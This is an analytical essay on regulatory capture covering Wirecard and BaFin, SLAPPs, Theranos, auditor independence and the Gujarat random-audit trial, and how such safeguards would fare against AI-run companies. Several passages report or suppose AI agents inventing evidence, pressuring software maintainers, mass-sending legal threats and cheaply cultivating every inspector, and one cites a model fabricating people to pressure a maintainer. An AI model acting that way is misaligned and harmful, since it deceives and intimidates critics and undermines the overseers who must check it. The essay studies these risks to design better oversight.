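The role of national pride is harder to assess. BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* reports that lawmakers on the inquiry blamed "political cronyism and the longing for a digital national champion", among other things. They did so in an election year, when the opposition wanted to embarrass the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who was running for chancellor. If Wirecard had encouraged that longing to win over officials, this would be a case of capture through a shared outlook. But admiration for a national champion can't be the whole explanation, because BaFin had already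 pursued short sellers in 2016, more than two years before Wirecard joined the DAX.

Wirecard lied, and BaFin's weaknesses made the lies easier to believe. This falls short of capture, because BaFin eventually acted against the company too. It filed its complaint against Wirecard two weeks before EY reported the forged confirmations, which a captured regulator would have been unlikely to do.

There is less evidence on the short-selling ban than on the accounts. ESMA left short selling out of its review. It had approved the ban in 2019, so it would have been judging its own decision as well as BaFin's. The investors' group Better Finance (2020) regretted that the review did not examine how BaFin had handled the press's warnings. The parliamentary inquiry did cover the ban, and the Bundestag (2021), Germany's federal parliament, published the inquiry's final report on 22 June 2021.

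### Reforms, sanctions and the trial

BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, and Roegele both left after the scandal. A law passed in 2021 ended the two-tier system, and since 2022 BaFin alone has examined companies' accounts. It can now question third parties and have premises searched. The law also restricted trading by BaFin's staff, required companies to change audit firms after ten years, and increased auditors' liability. These changes address several of the weaknesses above, but none stops BaFin from acting against critics before it has checked their claims.

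In 2023 Germany's audit oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal. An auditor that expects a penalty like EY's has less reason to refuse a client's demands than DeAngelo's model implies for a large firm, though EY also faced lawsuits and lost clients.

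The criminal trial of the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers began in December 2022. Prosecutors are due to make their closing argument on 10 December 2026, and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, published on 3 December 2026. In the indictment, prosecutors put the damage at €3 billion. Braun, who has been in custody since July 2020, says that the partner business was real and that others stole its profits without his knowledge. The presiding judge has called this speculation. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges, and the former chief accountant denies taking part. Jan Marsalek, the executive whom Braun blames, disappeared in 2020.

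### Could anyone have read the sign in 2019?

It was reasonable at the time for BaFin to suspect Wirecard's critics of market manipulation, although its use of its powers against them looks in hindsight like an obvious warning about its judgment. Short sellers had money at stake, and Zatarra had no record of publishing research. BaFin also had good grounds to examine trading records even if everything in the Financial Times was true, because trading on advance knowledge of an accurate article can be a crime.

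BaFin had also asked FREP to check Wirecard's accounts three days before the ban. The ban was public, but FREP's examination did not become public until the end of June 2020, so an investor in February 2019 would have thought that BaFin was investigating only the critics.

The order in which BaFin acted is more informative. The table uses dates from ESMA's summary of the main events:

| Accusation | BaFin's next step against critics | BaFin's next step on the accounts |
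| --- | --- | --- |
| Zatarra's report, February 2016 | Investigates traders, March 2016 | Sends an article to FREP, May 2016 |
| Forged contracts in Singapore, 30 January 2019 | Opens a manipulation investigation, 1 February | Asks FREP for an examination, 15 February |
| Doubts about the partner business, 29 March 2019 | Files a criminal complaint, 10 April | Asks FREP to include new allegations about it, 15 October |

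Each time, BaFin acted first against the critics. These comparisons cover only its first steps, and asking FREP a question takes no longer than opening an investigation, even though accounts take longer to examine than trading records. The third delay is the hardest to excuse, because BaFin reported the journalists within two weeks of the new accusation but took more than six months, and a further article, to ask FREP to examine the business they had written about.

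In February 2019 the ban alone was weak evidence that anything was wrong with BaFin or Wirecard. A careful observer could have asked whether any authority had found the articles false, and noticed that Singapore's police were treating the same allegations as a possible crime. By 10 April the evidence was much stronger, because Wirecard had admitted some errors and BaFin still had no finding that the reports were wrong. Even then, it would have justified an independent check of the accounts, but not the conclusion that Wirecard was a fraud. Nobody has counted how often regulators investigate the critics of honest companies, so one case can't show how reliably such investigations indicate a problem.

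An AI-run company could exploit the same difference in powers, since it comes from the law rather than from who runs the company. It might also find it easier to invent evidence against critics. Claude Mythos 5 made up several people to pressure a software maintainer, and an agent could in principle make up witnesses to an extortion plot, though none is known to have done so. Delaware's draft would let only the owner sue in the company's name, but an agent could still send a tip to a regulator, because a tip isn't a lawsuit. The Singapore story began with documents from a whistleblower, and a company with hardly any employees might not have a whistleblower.

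## Legal threats against journalists, short sellers and whistleblowers

Wirecard's critics had no official power over the company, yet they found evidence of fraud long before its auditor or regulator acted on it. Outsiders often do. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who exposed each one. In 152 cases it wasn't the company's own board or management:

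| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

The media's share rises to 24% if larger frauds count for more, probably because reporters gain most from big stories. Employees' true share may be higher than 17%, since some news stories could have started with an employee's secret tip.

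Exposing a fraud is usually bad for the person who does it. In a study by Dyck and colleagues (2010), 82% of the employees publicly named as having exposed a fraud said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors who didn't expose their client's fraud. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where this law often applies, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues therefore recommended similar rewards for reporting other corporate frauds, and Congress created them for tips to the SEC later that year.

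Employees are the largest group in the table. If an AI-run organization had none, any means of silencing its other critics would matter more.

### How a lawsuit can work even if it fails

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit brought mainly to silence a critic through cost and fear. *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (Keating, Knowles-Gardner and Greenberg, 2025) estimates that the median cost of defeating a meritless defamation suit is $39,000, and some cases cost millions. A case can last for years, and an editor may hold back further stories until it ends. During discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, the company that sued may learn who talked to the reporter. Many American states let reporters protect their sources, but a former employee who posts criticism online may have no such protection.

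Suppose a freelance reporter has an accurate story and would gain *B* from publishing it. The chance of a suit is *s*, and defending it would cost *C*. Publishing pays if

*B* > *s* × *C*

With invented chances of a suit and a gain of $5,000 from the story, the comparison looks like this:

| Company | Chance of a suit | Cost if sued | Expected cost | Publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely sues | 10% | $39,000 | $3,900 | Yes |
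| Known for suing | 30% | $39,000 | $11,700 | No |
| Known for suing, but the loser repays 80% of the reporter's costs | 30% | $7,800 | $2,340 | Yes |

A company can gain from a suit it is sure to lose if the suit deters other reporters. Suppose it spends $100,000 on a suit, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second, and ten other reporters then drop stories that would each have cost it $50,000 in sales. The company comes out $400,000 ahead. The table also understates reporters' fear, because a reporter with $20,000 in savings can't treat a 10% chance of a $39,000 bill as a $3,900 bill. The story's value to the public doesn't enter the reporter's calculation, even if the story would save investors millions.

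Counts of real SLAPPs are rough. First Amendment Watch, a group at New York University, documented 500 alleged cases in American courts in 2024, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025). The group included only cases in which a judge cited an anti-SLAPP law, so it missed suits in states without one. Judges dismissed 49% of the cases, and 66% of the 69 cases that involved the media. They did not dismiss the rest, so a defendant who calls a suit a SLAPP isn't always right.

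### Companies that fight short sellers

In 1996, short sellers accused Solv-Ex of fraud. The company claimed it could cheaply extract oil from tar sands. It urged shareholders to withdraw their share certificates from their brokers, which would make it harder for short sellers to borrow shares. It then hired private investigators and sued a well-known short seller for spreading false information. Solv-Ex went bankrupt in 1997, and a court later ruled that it had defrauded investors.

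*Go Down Fighting* (Lamont, 2012) covers 327 episodes between 1977 and 2002 in which 266 American companies fought short sellers. The companies accused short sellers of lying or conspiring, sued them, asked regulators to investigate them, or made their own shares harder to borrow. Over the following year, the companies' shares trailed the market by an average of 2.34% a month, which compounds to about 25%. The gap was still around 2% a month after Lamont adjusted for company size, valuation and recent returns. Companies that only made accusations did about as badly as those that sued.

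Lamont's explanation is that obstructing short sellers keeps a share price too high, and that the price then takes months or years to fall. The companies themselves blamed the falls on manipulation by short sellers. Lamont doubts this because many of the companies turned out to be frauds. In 1989, for example, officials from three companies complained to Congress about short sellers. Prosecutors later charged the presidents of two of the companies with fraud, and the SEC found that the third company had made false statements.

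However, some companies targeted by short sellers are innocent and have good reason to call the authorities. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a trader who had lost money betting against the technology company Emulex, sent out a fake press release announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. The shares lost more than half their value within minutes. They recovered the same day after Emulex denied the story, and Jakob went to prison.

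Hostility toward short sellers is therefore a useful warning sign for a group of companies but a weak one for any single company. Of the monthly returns that Lamont measured, 41% were at least as high as the market's. The companies had also attracted unusually many short sellers before they reacted, and Lamont didn't compare them with companies that had attracted as many but didn't react. The short sellers' interest alone may have predicted some of the low returns. Low returns are also evidence of an inflated share price, which doesn't always involve misconduct.

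### Theranos

Theranos, a California company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so short sellers couldn't bet against it. Two young laboratory workers, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, were largely responsible for bringing its problems to light. Both saw unreliable results and left in 2014. Shultz had complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and to a New York State laboratory official. His grandfather, former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board but at first believed Holmes.

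In 2015 Theranos learned that the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou was asking questions, and suspected Shultz of being a source. Company lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement and name other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit, sent to an address almost nobody knew she was using. She then wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, and in January 2016 the agency announced that practices at the company's California laboratory put patients in immediate danger. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

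Theranos was entitled to protect genuine trade secrets, but its legal threat cost Shultz's family a fortune even though the company never won a case against him. A worker whose parents couldn't pay for lawyers might well have signed what the company wanted.

### Laws against abusive suits

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) requires member states to let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded suits early when they target people who speak out on matters of public interest. If a critic asks for dismissal, the claimant has to substantiate the claim. Judges can penalize a claimant who abuses the courts and make them pay the critic's full legal costs, unless the costs are excessive. Signs of abuse include inflated claims, several suits over similar matters, and threats before or during the case.

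The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, though member states can go further. It would not have applied to BaFin's criminal complaint against the two journalists who wrote about Wirecard. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*, a coalition of campaign groups documented 1,303 SLAPPs in Europe from 2010 to 2024, of which 8.5% met the cross-border condition. The coalition opposes such suits and decides for itself what counts as one, but even a large error would leave most cases outside the directive. Most intimidation also ends with a threatening letter and never reaches a court.

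EU member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (Van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in seven of the 26 countries bound by the directive: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. The International Press Institute cites a stricter assessment by press-freedom groups, which found that France and Malta had only partly implemented the directive. On 15 July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026).

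In the United States, 40 states and the District of Columbia had anti-SLAPP laws by March 2026, according to the Reporters Committee's *Anti-SLAPP Legal Guide*. The stronger laws halt discovery once a critic asks for dismissal, which protects sources and keeps costs down. They also make a claimant who loses at this stage pay the critic's legal fees. Massachusetts's law protects only people who petition the government, while California's protects speech on any public issue. There is no federal anti-SLAPP law, so a company may look for a court where critics have less protection.

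Delaware adopted a strong version in September 2025, as the Reporters Committee notes. If the owner of one of Delaware's proposed AI companies sued a critic in the state's courts, the critic could use that law.

Even a strong law can't entirely remove the cost of defending a suit. A long libel suit nearly bankrupted the Center for Investigative Reporting in California, according to its general counsel. These laws can also hurt claimants who really were defamed but need discovery to prove it. Nobody seems to have measured how many abusive suits the laws prevent.

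### AI developers and their critics

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. One former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, still refused to sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise, but the threat could already have kept people quiet for years.

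California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. The act doesn't protect disclosures to reporters or offer a reward. An employee like Shultz, who found unreliable medical results, would probably have to rely on California's older law protecting people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

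SB 53 wouldn't apply to an AI-run company that only uses someone else's model, because such a company isn't a developer. Its AI agents aren't employees, and as far as anyone has tested, the company could retrain an agent that reported it without breaking any current whistleblower law.

OpenAI's disputes with outside critics are harder to judge. In 2025 it subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of its defense against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its conversion to a for-profit structure. That October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had supported the California AI safety bill SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him a subpoena at home during dinner. OpenAI requested his private messages about the bill with legislators, former OpenAI employees and others.

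OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. Asking about funding is ordinary in a lawsuit, and hidden sponsors are a real problem, as FirstEnergy's nonprofits showed. But concern about funding does not easily explain the request for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas. The subpoenas may have been meant to intimidate, or lawyers may have asked for too much, but small nonprofits would have faced legal bills in either case.

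*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and civil society groups as part of the AI industry's resistance to regulation. The paper relies on other people's reports and does not measure how common retaliation is. People rather than AI agents made the decisions in all of OpenAI's disputes.

### When a threat costs almost nothing

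A lawyer might charge $1,000 for a threatening letter, so a company normally sends one only to critics who worry it. An AI agent could send one to everyone who posts a bad review. If each recipient paid a lawyer $500 to read the letter, 1,000 letters would cost the critics $500,000 and the company almost nothing.

Legal threats might also become less frightening, because a letter that is free to send, unlike one that costs $1,000, isn't evidence that the sender is willing to spend money on the dispute. Critics could use AI to check whether a threat has any legal basis and might learn to ignore most threats, but they might then ignore a serious one too. Hostility toward critics would also become a less reliable warning sign, because an AI agent might send the same letter whether the criticism was true or false.

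Lawsuits will probably stay more expensive than letters. In American courts a company generally can't represent itself and needs a licensed lawyer, whom a judge can punish for a baseless filing. This puts a human check on an AI-run company's lawsuits that its letters don't face. The check is imperfect because lawyers also use AI. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief written with ChatGPT's help in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented. The opposing lawyers hadn't noticed, so the court found the problem itself. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed hundreds of court cases involving material invented by AI, many brought by people without lawyers.

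Those cases show that careless AI-written filings already burden courts, but most did not involve attempts to silence critics. No AI agent running a company is known to have threatened a critic with a lawsuit, though agents have put other kinds of pressure on software maintainers who rejected their work. An agent could also compare the laws of dozens of countries and recommend suing where a critic's defense would be most expensive. The EU directive addresses part of this problem by letting people in the EU seek compensation at home if a claimant from outside the EU brings an abusive suit against them in a foreign court.

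## Which rules keep overseers independent

Anti-SLAPP laws protect critics who have no official power over a company. Governments have also tried several kinds of rules to stop companies from influencing auditors and regulators, who do have such power. The table ranks these rules by the strength of the evidence for them, strongest first.

| Rule | Evidence | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open | Cost in expertise |
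| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment, central pay and back-checks | A randomized trial | Hiring a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one | Bribing the auditor after assignment | The auditor starts out knowing little about the client |
| Compulsory rotation of auditors | Several comparisons, mixed results | The pull of many years of future fees | Shopping for a lenient successor | Each new auditor has to learn the business |
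| Limits on consulting for audit clients | Mostly correlations, mixed results | Rewarding leniency with extra work | The audit fee itself | The auditor learns less from other work |
| Limits on later jobs | A theoretical model and indirect evidence | Rewarding leniency with a job | Bribes, and favors to friends or relatives | Fewer specialists move between agency and industry |
| Protection from dismissal | No direct test | Getting a politician to fire a strict official | Budget cuts and new appointments | Incompetent officials are harder to replace |

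### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that nobody trusted the system. Auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

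The researchers and the board tried a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half of the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, which was nearly twice the usual price and enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges also repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate about $700.

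Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The gap between audits and repeat measurements was largest for particles in smoke, where auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit and the repeat measurements showed 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their share of readings within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new one. This means the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from a better group of auditors.

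Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the effect shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

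The trial can't show which of the four measures mattered, since every plant under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but something else may have changed at the same time. The measures also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business without random assignment. Limiting how long a firm could audit the same plant was evidently not enough alone, since the old system already barred firms from doing so for more than three years in a row.

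Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. The research funder 3ie, which had supported the trial, announced then that someone would also double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reported that officials were still only reading the audit reports and that nobody was repeating measurements on site. No official gave a reason, but the brief suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of the existing auditors.

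The blogger gulzar05 had predicted something like this in *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017). Committed research staff ran the back-checks during the trial, and the post argues that a double audit is too demanding for a weak public agency. The criticism seems fair, though limited, and it means that nobody knows how much of the 80% improvement remains in the version Gujarat uses.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment by itself. Mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets until a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw. Each town switched only when its current auditor's term ended, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, so towns that had switched could be compared with towns that hadn't. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that the draw improved towns'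 budget surpluses and debt repayments, mainly because the towns raised more tax. The effect was largest where the risk of capture had been highest. It was also larger where the auditors were more expert, so drawing from a pool of independent but inexpert auditors would probably achieve less. The study measures outcomes the national government wanted from towns, which aren't quite the same as honest reporting.

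Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year because a large company's accounts are harder to understand than a factory's chimney emissions.

### Rotation and limits on consulting

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of rotating the firms too. When the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, raised the idea again in 2011, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid it, and the PCAOB dropped it. European Union rules adopted in 2014 require listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender.

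Rotation lowers the future profit in DeAngelo's condition as an auditor's time runs out. In the earlier example, that profit falls from $6.7 million with ten years left to $1.8 million with two, and to nothing in the final year. Auditors should therefore be strictest at the end of their time. This happened in Italy, where companies appointed auditors for three years and could renew twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that auditors became more conservative in the last term, when they could no longer win reappointment.

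In South Korea, however, Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that compulsory rotation raised audit fees without improving quality. Rotation also means losing expertise. Congress's investigative agency reported in 2003 that nearly all large audit firms expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20%, though the firms had an obvious interest in saying so.

Changing the audit partner loses less knowledge than changing the firm, because the firm keeps its files and most of its staff. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors in China made more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. Partner rotation seems like the better option, but it doesn't reduce the firm's own incentive to keep the client.

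Sarbanes-Oxley also bans audit firms from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of accounting systems. Tax advice is still legal if the board's audit committee approves it. The EU has its own list of banned services and caps fees for other non-audit work at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. A company that pays $1 million a year for its audit can buy up to $700,000 of other work from its auditor. A weakness of this cap is that companies that pay more for their audits may also buy more consulting.

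There is little evidence that such limits improve audits. Studies of consulting fees and going-concern warnings conflict, as described earlier. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal auditing, both of which Congress had banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because tax work teaches an auditor about the client. But companies that bought some other services had more corrections, so the study doesn't show that all consulting is harmless.

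Several proposals would apply these rules to auditors of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limits on the other services auditors sell to developers, public registers of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer. It also acknowledges that some exceptions may be necessary because the pool of experts is small. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favors having a regulator choose the auditors or pay them from a central fund. The Gujarat trial supports that idea better than any study supports limits on consulting, but nobody has tried it with AI developers.

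### Jobs after office

A cooling-off period makes officials wait, often for a year or two, before they lobby their old agency or work for a company they oversaw. Findings differ among the revolving-door studies described earlier on how often the hope of a job makes officials lenient, so these studies don't show whether waiting periods are worth having.

De Chiara and Schwarz argue that a partial ban on officials joining the companies they oversee can work better than a full ban. Under their rule, an official may later work for a company only after reporting proof that its product is unsafe, so the company can't reward silence with a job. Industry still gets some former officials' knowledge, and the agency can still recruit people who hope to move to industry later.

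The alternative is to pay officials for the problems they find, which becomes expensive if the company is patient. In the earlier example, a patient company could credibly promise an official a premium of 2.8, while hiding proof cost the official only 0.5. The government would therefore have to offer at least 2.3 for the proof, whereas a conditional ban requires no bonus.

Under this rule, an official who inspects a safe product has nothing to report and loses the chance of an industry job through no fault of her own. Officials in the model can't invent evidence, but a real inspector who wants an industry job might exaggerate a small defect. De Chiara and Schwarz add that a company might spend less on safety so that officials find problems and it can hire them. Barring officials from industry jobs can also push a company back toward bribes. De Chiara and Schwarz doubt that one cooling-off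 period would suit every agency.

Nobody seems to have tested a conditional ban, but there is indirect evidence that officials care about ordinary ones. Some American restrictions on work after leaving government apply only above a certain salary, and Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that unusually many federal salaries fall just below that threshold. Officials apparently give up pay to stay exempt, which suggests that the restrictions are also easy to avoid.

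### Protection from dismissal

None of this helps an official whom a politician can fire at a company's request. From 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress bar the president from removing the heads of some agencies without a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without giving a reason, although the Court decided only that one case.

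The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection against being fired. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that ruling narrow. The administration had fired a governor without letting her argue her case. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly fire lower officials whom agency heads appoint.

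The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove those who use it. There is also a practical argument for allowing removal, since protection from dismissal also protects officials whom industry has already won over. Electing regulators can also help defend against industry influence. Besley and Coate found in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that household electricity was cheaper in American states where voters elected the utility regulators than in states where politicians appointed them.

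Congress could still require a larger majority before an agency acts, so that members of both parties have to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could slow an agency or stop it from acting. The requirement could also help a company that only wants the agency not to act. On a five-member board, blocking a penalty takes three votes under simple majority rule but only two if the board needs four votes to act.

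Separate funding does little to protect a board whose members can be dismissed, as the PCAOB shows. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects. But the SEC approves its budget and appoints its members, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010 the SEC can dismiss them at will. It dismissed the chair in 2021. The next chair left in July 2025 after the SEC's new head asked her to resign.

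The PCAOB's budget for 2027 is $350 million, down from about $400 million in 2025 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its present chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has outlined a new inspection program (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a rule requiring the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control. In August the board was also about to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The chief auditor was due to leave in July after 17 years (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*).

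None of this shows that audit firms influenced the board. New leaders may think the old rules' burdens outweighed their benefits.

### What would hold against an AI-run organization

Nobody has tested these rules on an AI-run organization, so the comparison below is inference. The particular worry is that an AI agent could cultivate every official who might be assigned its case.

Random assignment would still take away the organization's power to hire and fire its overseer, which may be most of the benefit. It also hides who will get the case, but that helps only if influence is expensive. Suppose any of 40 inspectors might visit a company, and a lenient one is worth $100,000 to it. If a lobbyist's time costs $5,000 per inspector, winning over all 40 costs $200,000, more than the company would gain. If an AI agent can do it for $50 each, the total is $2,000. The pool would then need more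 than 2,000 inspectors to make the effort unprofitable, and Delaware's committee would have ten voting members. The company could spend even less by promising a job, since it would have to pay only the inspector who turns up.

Back-checks look more reliable, provided the second team collects its own evidence. In Gujarat the engineers took their own samples of chimney emissions, which friendly correspondence can't change. A second auditor who reads the same agent-written documents as the first adds much less. Both teams could still lie, so they should come from separate pools. Given what happened in Gujarat, getting an agency to pay for back-checks at all may be the harder problem.

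Several overseers with separate funding would help if any one of them could expose the organization alone. The protection is weaker if they all fail for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from reliability engineering to describe AI auditors that share a model or other software. Let *γ* be the chance that a shared flaw makes all of them miss a fault, *q* the chance that each misses it for reasons of its own, and *k* the number of auditors. The chance that all of them miss it is

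*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ

If *γ* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, one auditor misses 44% of faults, two miss 27% and five miss just over 20%, and adding more auditors never brings the figure below 20%. Two auditors who share nothing would together miss only 19%, even if each missed 44% alone. The formula describes software, but a campaign that persuades every overseer would have much the same effect. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit by its weakest point: who controls the auditor, what software it shares with the client, or who could have altered the evidence. They calculated their results from assumed values, not from real audits.

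A ban on contact outside recorded channels would directly target an AI-run organization's efforts to cultivate relationships with its overseers. American agencies already restrict private contact with officials who are deciding formal cases. The rule could require the organization to send everything through one portal, addressed to the agency and never to a named inspector, with a limit of perhaps ten pages a month. The limit would make contact scarce again, even if the organization could write far more with little effort. Other overseers could read the record and see whether the organization was telling each of them something different.

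Under this rule, the organization could still reach its overseers through politicians, nonprofits and its human owner. The agency would also learn less, because companies explain things in conversation that they won't put in writing. Software might make some of these conversations safer. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a separate model that oversees a conversation in which an AI system with a hidden goal tries to persuade someone. Its subjects were ordinary users and simulated people rather than officials. An inspector would also have to be sure that the organization couldn't influence the overseeing model.

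Back-checks with independently collected evidence seem the best single choice, because they work even if the organization has won over the first inspector. Recorded channels come next, though the case for them rests on reasoning alone. Moss and Carpenter say research on preventing capture is still at an early stage, even for human-run companies. An agency could add to that research fairly cheaply by letting half of its inspectors, chosen at random, talk freely with the AI-run companies they visit, restricting the other half to the portal, and then sending a second team to see which group had missed more.

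## Telling entrenchment from ordinary political activity

A regulator who wants to restrict an AI-run company's contacts with inspectors needs a way to tell entrenchment from ordinary political activity. So does an owner considering retraining the company's agent. Researchers have worked longest on the closely related problem of proving that an industry has captured its regulator.

### What would prove capture

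Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They compare it to a murder case. If a father and son have a bitter argument and someone murders the father days later, the police have reason to investigate the son but not to convict him. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- state what the public interest required, precisely enough that evidence could prove the statement wrong
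- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move

Showing that an industry benefits from a decision isn't enough to show entrenchment, because almost every decision benefits somebody. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and many scholars have blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report that the records, on closer examination, contain essentially no evidence of this. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision.

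Motive isn't enough to identify entrenchment either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come to see things as the railroads did. His letter shows only that he expected the railroads to capture the commission, though writers have often quoted it as evidence that they did.

The best-known case, the airlines' alleged takeover of the Civil Aeronautics Board, comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, but even here they consider the proof that the airlines caused the board's decisions incomplete. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) nevertheless states as fact that airlines took over the board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

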